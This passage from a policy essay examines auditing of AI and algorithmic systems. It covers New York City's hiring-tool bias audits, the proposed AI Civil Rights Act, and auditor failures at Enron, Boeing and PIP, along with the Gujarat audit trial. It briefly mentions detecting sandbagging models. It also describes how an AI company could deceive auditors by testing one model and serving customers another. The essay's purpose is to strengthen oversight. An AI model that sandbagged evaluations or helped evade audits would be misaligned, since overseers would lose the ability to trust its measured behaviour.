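By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for an audit that employers present as reassurance.

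The law lets auditors pool data from different jobs and employers. The resulting averages can also hide bias, and a company may publish an audit that contains almost nothing about its own hiring. In this invented example, the tool favours a different group for each type of job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
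| Finance jobs | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

A Stanford study of 4 million applications found roughly this pattern in a real tool (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). When the researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the tool disadvantaged their group. Similarly, a statewide average could hide the fact that a signature checker rejected too many young voters in one county and too many old voters in another.

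Finally, the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The reports that Wright and colleagues collected left out a fifth of their impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

### What employers and vendors changed

Defenders of the law can point to some changes in behaviour. Within a month of the law taking effect, five software vendors had published audits, although it places no duty on them. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using AI hiring tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described others becoming more cautious. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

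These changes don't show that hiring became fairer. A vendor with good results has a commercial reason to publish them, and an employer that drops a tool goes back to human recruiters, whose bias the law doesn't measure. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but an impact ratio can't establish that.

Connecticut's SB5 draws on New York's law but does not require bias audits; from October 2027, it will require employers to notify people about hiring tools (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts may consider an employer's own testing when they hear discrimination claims. This gives employers some reason to test, although an employer that expects a bad result may choose not to.

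### The AI Civil Rights Act

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, the proposed federal law that covers elections and health care but not the military, would require audits of many more decisions. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the House version in December 2025, and AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* lists it as not enacted. The bill would require a yearly assessment by the company using the algorithm, in addition to the evaluation before release.

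The election provisions in the version of the bill before the U.S. Congress cover decisions about whether voters have proved their identity, and voter-roll maintenance that relies on a new source of information. They might not cover a simple matching program like the one Texas used in 2019, because the bill applies only to machine learning and techniques of similar or greater complexity, unless the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adds others.

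The company would decide for itself whether harm was plausible, and so whether it needed an independent auditor. The bill would therefore keep some of the main weakness of New York's law. But a company that found no plausible harm would have to give the FTC written reasons, which the agency could check. The bill would also change the other causes of failure.

| Problem in New York | What the bill would change | What could still go wrong |
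|---|---|---|
| Employers avoid coverage by giving the tool less weight | It covers tools that only help a person decide | The company makes the first judgement about harm |
| Enforcement depends on complaints to one department | The FTC, states and individuals could all sue | People may not realise that an algorithm harmed them |
| Auditors lack data | Companies must take reasonable steps to give auditors what they need | A vendor can refuse a customer's auditor if it supplies an independent report on its own policies and practices |
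| The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity | It adds age, disability, religion and other characteristics | Small groups may still provide too little data |
| Audits are scattered across websites | The FTC would publish them in one searchable place | The database could take about two and a half years to open |

The bill's penalties would make hiding a bad result much riskier, because states could seek $15,000 per violation or 4% of a company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill sets no numerical pass mark, but a company would have to take reasonable measures against any harm the audit identified. The company, rather than the auditor, would also have to certify that harm was unlikely and that the benefits probably outweighed it.

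The bill's yearly assessment may not cover public bodies. It applies to anyone who uses an algorithm for a "commercial act", which would include a private hospital but probably not a county election office. The vendor of the county's signature checker would need an evaluation before selling it, because the bill explicitly covers developers who build for governments. But the bill might not require anyone to check afterwards how many genuine ballots the tool had put at risk in that county.

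The bill's definition of harm creates a different problem for hospitals. It covers adverse effects tied to a protected characteristic, uses of force or coercion, and violations of constitutional rights. Removing eligible voters from the rolls would probably count, but a sepsis predictor's failures probably would not if they affected every group equally. Its vendor could then record "no plausible harm" and avoid an audit. A separate clause requires algorithms to perform reasonably well and as advertised, which would let the FTC act after the tool had failed. Congress could require an audit before then by defining harm to include serious physical injury to anyone.

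## How other industries audit, and where their auditors failed

Employers in New York City choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring tools. This arrangement is normal in other industries too. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and a client who gets a bad report can try another firm.

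Checks on company accounts, aircraft, medical devices and factory pollution have been compulsory for decades, so their failures are much better documented than those of AI audits. The last two columns of the table describe practice before later reforms.

| Question | Company accounts (US) | Aircraft (US) | Breast implants (EU) | Factory pollution (Gujarat, India) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor examine? | Financial statements and controls | The aircraft's design and tests | The maker's quality system and design file | Air and water samples |
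| Against what standard? | Accounting and auditing standards | Federal safety regulations | EU device law | Numerical pollution limits |
| Who is the auditor? | A firm the company hires | The government, partly through the manufacturer's own staff | An assessor the maker hires | A firm the factory hires |
| With what access? | Accounts, contracts and staff | Extensive, but the government depends on what the manufacturer's staff pass on | Documents and site visits | Three visits a year, on dates set in advance |
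| What follows from failure? | The auditor can refuse a clean opinion, which alarms investors | The manufacturer can't sell the aircraft | The maker can't sell the device | Fines, closure or loss of water and electricity |

### Inspecting the accountants

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so an Andersen partner who challenged the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Andersen collapsed in 2002.

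Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It limited the other services that auditors can sell to their audit clients and moved the job of hiring the auditor from the company's managers to a committee of its directors, though the company still pays the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but as Duflo and colleagues note, Congress left that out.

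The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the SEC that inspects the auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. If it didn't, they record a deficiency, although PCAOB (2026) cautions that the company's accounts may still be right.

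*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives these deficiency rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in a year. It had earlier risen from 12% in 2020 to 26%, according to Thomson Reuters. Other auditors do much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

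George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), doubts the Big Four accounting firms' latest inspection results. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds that chance alone produced the fall in their deficiency rate at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its own improvement. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to delete findings, partly because the board signed off two of the four reports in May and EY's only in late July. He admits that this is speculation. Inspectors may also have picked easier audits than the year before. The law keeps the process confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the audits got better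 or the inspections got softer.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has lost political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. The idea is sound, since nobody else is likely to notice that an auditor has become careless. But the PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body needs secure funding and should publish enough for outsiders to interpret its figures. Every year it could pick some audits at random by a fixed rule and report those results separately from the results of audits it chose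 for their risk.

Inspectors could test AI auditors by giving them models with planted faults, as researchers did in the blind exercises, and checking whether they find them. Accounting inspectors mostly lack such a test. An auditor who missed four out of five planted faults could not easily dismiss the result as a matter of the inspector's judgement.

### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. The law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees therefore act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries.

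In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Both had new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In each crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Democratic staff in the House spent 18 months investigating how the 737 MAX had won approval. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. In several cases, Boeing employees acting for the agency raised a problem inside the company but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

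The government's own staff also faced pressure. FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favor, and 56% of its aircraft-certification staff said in a later survey that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Having the FAA do every check itself would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House transportation committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. Compliance audits of AI developers can likewise miss dangers that the rules don't cover.

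The FAA also certified the MAX as an amended version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Short reviews are reasonable for modest changes, but MCAS could override the pilots even though it was a small part of the aircraft by most measures. A rule for AI updates should be based on what a change allows the system to do, such as entering prescriptions, however little of the model or software the developer has altered.

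The advantage of delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any visiting inspector, just as AI developers' staff know theirs. A law that relied on those staff would at least have to make them report safety concerns directly to the regulator and protect them from dismissal for doing so. Congress adopted related rules for aircraft in December 2020, when it required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and outlawed interference with employees who act for the FAA.

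### What TÜV Rheinland didn't have to check

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for that use. Under EU law, it needed a certificate from a notified body, as some high-risk AI systems will. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, whose job included auditing PIP's quality system and examining the implant's design, according to National Law Review. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reported that TÜV maintained it was not responsible for testing the actual implants.

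The fraud came out in March 2010, when the French medicines regulator inspected PIP. PIP's implants ruptured unusually often, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company wasn't buying the approved silicone.

The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court ruled that the device law at the time gave a notified body no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. An assessor that never looked for evidence could therefore go a long time without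 triggering the stricter duty.

The court left TÜV's liability to national law, and French judges disagreed for years. An appeal court cleared the firm in 2015. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold it liable. France's highest court later confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. By then many victims had waited more than a decade. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported awards to 13 women averaging €16,555.

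The case heavily influenced the EU's new device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products.

An AI company could cheat much as PIP did, by showing the auditor its full-size model and then serving customers a compressed version that is cheaper to run and makes more mistakes. An auditor who only reads documents and tests what the company hands over would miss this. The auditor could check for it inexpensively by opening an ordinary customer account under another name, repeating a few hundred of the original tests and comparing the answers. For a closer check, the auditor could read the server logs that record which version answered which request, the equivalent of PIP's invoices. Five years between surprise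 checks would be much too long, since most models are out of date within a year.

### The Gujarat trial

These three histories show that conflicted or restricted auditors can miss very serious problems, but each failure had several causes and there was no comparison group. We can't tell, for example, whether an auditor chosen by the stock exchange would have done better at Enron. Duflo and colleagues were able to run such a comparison in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

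Since 1996 the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired its own auditor, and everybody involved thought the results were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, and some auditors evidently saved money by not taking the samples.

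The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on all 473 eligible plants around its two largest cities. They randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
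- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

The researchers also remeasured emissions at some of the plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, but the true share was 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a made-up number would attract little attention.

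| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Average emissions six months after the last audits | – | Lower by 0.21 standard deviations |

False reports fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

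J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% drop in emissions. This result is less certain than the one on false reports. Part of the drop comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

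The way the regulator punished violations probably explains why. It rarely punished small violations severely, but when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off utilities. Once the audits became accurate, the worst polluters faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, and they were the ones that cleaned up. Honest audits changed behaviour where a penalty was likely to follow, so they may achieve less under AI laws where a bad finding leads only to a published summary.

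This is the strongest evidence here on who should choose and pay an auditor, because the researchers assigned the rules at random and measured actual pollution separately. But the trial tested the four parts only together, so it can't show how much each contributed or support a legislature in copying just one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Auditors known for leniency would still win customers if their work was rechecked but factories could choose them, and a factory could quietly pay a randomly assigned auditor for a good report if nobody rechecked it.

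Gujarat adopted the system across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can choose one, and the factory pays a fixed fee. 3ie, which funded the research, attributes the reform partly to unusual local politics: a court had ordered the audits, and industry, auditors and the regulator all agreed they weren't working. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements since. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

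### Using the Gujarat rules for AI

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose its auditor. Under a law modelled on Gujarat, a public body would pick an auditor at random from those qualified for the type of system and pay it a set fee, funded by a levy on developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients, and this model is the obvious one to try.

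An auditor may need months to understand a large AI developer's systems, so drawing a new auditor every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits, such as those of company accounts, and three years might suit an AI developer.

Rechecking is harder when each auditor has few clients. In Gujarat one team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If the team invented all its results and engineers rechecked each plant with a probability of 20%, the chance that they would recheck at least one was

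1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 96%

An auditor of frontier AI developers might have two clients. If inspectors recheck 20% of audits, the chance that they recheck at least one of that auditor's two is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. To raise that chance to 90%, they would have to recheck about 68% of such audits, so they might as well recheck all of them. A 20% sample would work well for signature checkers or hospital tools, where one firm could audit dozens of products.

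AI audits are easier to recheck than factory audits. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. With AI, an inspector can freeze the exact version of the model that the auditor tested and run the same tests again. Answers may vary a little because many models choose their words partly at random, but a large difference would need an explanation.

If the fee for an audit is less than the cost of the work it's supposed to include, the auditor is probably skipping some of that work. For example, testing a county's signature checker requires thousands of signatures from volunteers, so a county offered an audit for $2,000 should ask how many signatures the auditor plans to collect.

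### Where the comparison breaks down

A pollution auditor knows what to measure and what number to compare it with. Accountants have detailed standards, and aircraft engineers have a long record of how wings, engines and sensors fail. But no one has a complete list of a general-purpose AI model's uses, let alone its failures. AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing developed 12 new versions of the 737 in half a century, while leading AI companies release a new model every few months.

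Better incentives can't make up for the lack of a working method. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to take a sample but often had a reason not to. The team that tried to find sandbagging models was motivated to get it right, yet wrongly accused all three innocent models. Random assignment and central payment would make AI auditors more willing to report what they find, but wouldn't improve their tests' ability to detect faults.

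Supporters of audits reply that the older industries didn't start with good standards either. Congress made public companies submit audited accounts in the early 1930s. In 1938 McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, was found to have invented about $19 million of assets, much of it stock in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. The profession made inspecting stock in person standard practice only after that. Surprise visits to European medical device makers also came after the PIP breast implant scandal.

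The reply works well for narrow tools. A sepsis predictor has one job, and its errors can be counted, so auditors could start with imperfect standards and improve them as hospitals report failures. The reply is weaker for the most capable models. Accountants learned from frauds that mostly cost money, but an industry might not survive to learn from its first failure if that failure is an engineered disease.

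### How many auditors, and at what price?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of people qualified to audit AI, partly because no widely accepted licence or examination defines who is qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, which would at least produce a register that somebody could count. They would also let auditors form consortia, so that no single organisation would need to employ experts in security, biology and corporate governance.

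The demand for auditors can be roughly estimated, though the inputs here are guesses. If five frontier developers each needed ten auditors for six months a year, the work would take 25 full-time specialists. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, most of which use more than one AI tool. If each had to check just one tool a year and the job took one person two weeks, the work would take 12,000 weeks, or about 250 full-time people.

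The two shortages need different solutions. The 25 specialists must understand the most advanced models, and the companies they would audit are also trying to hire them. The 250 need to know statistics and some clinical practice, and need access to patient records. Many hospitals already employ people with those skills to monitor the quality of care. A national auditor could write the test plan and train these hospital staff.

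Cost is a less serious obstacle for large developers, given that Enron was paying $25 million for its yearly audit a quarter of a century ago. A small vendor of election software would struggle to pay even the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most limited audit, but testing one narrow tool should cost far less than auditing a whole company.

A shortage of auditors also makes them harder to discipline. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, large companies could still choose among four big accounting firms. If only two organisations could audit a frontier developer, a regulator that barred one for bad work would leave the other with every client and little reason to fear the same penalty.
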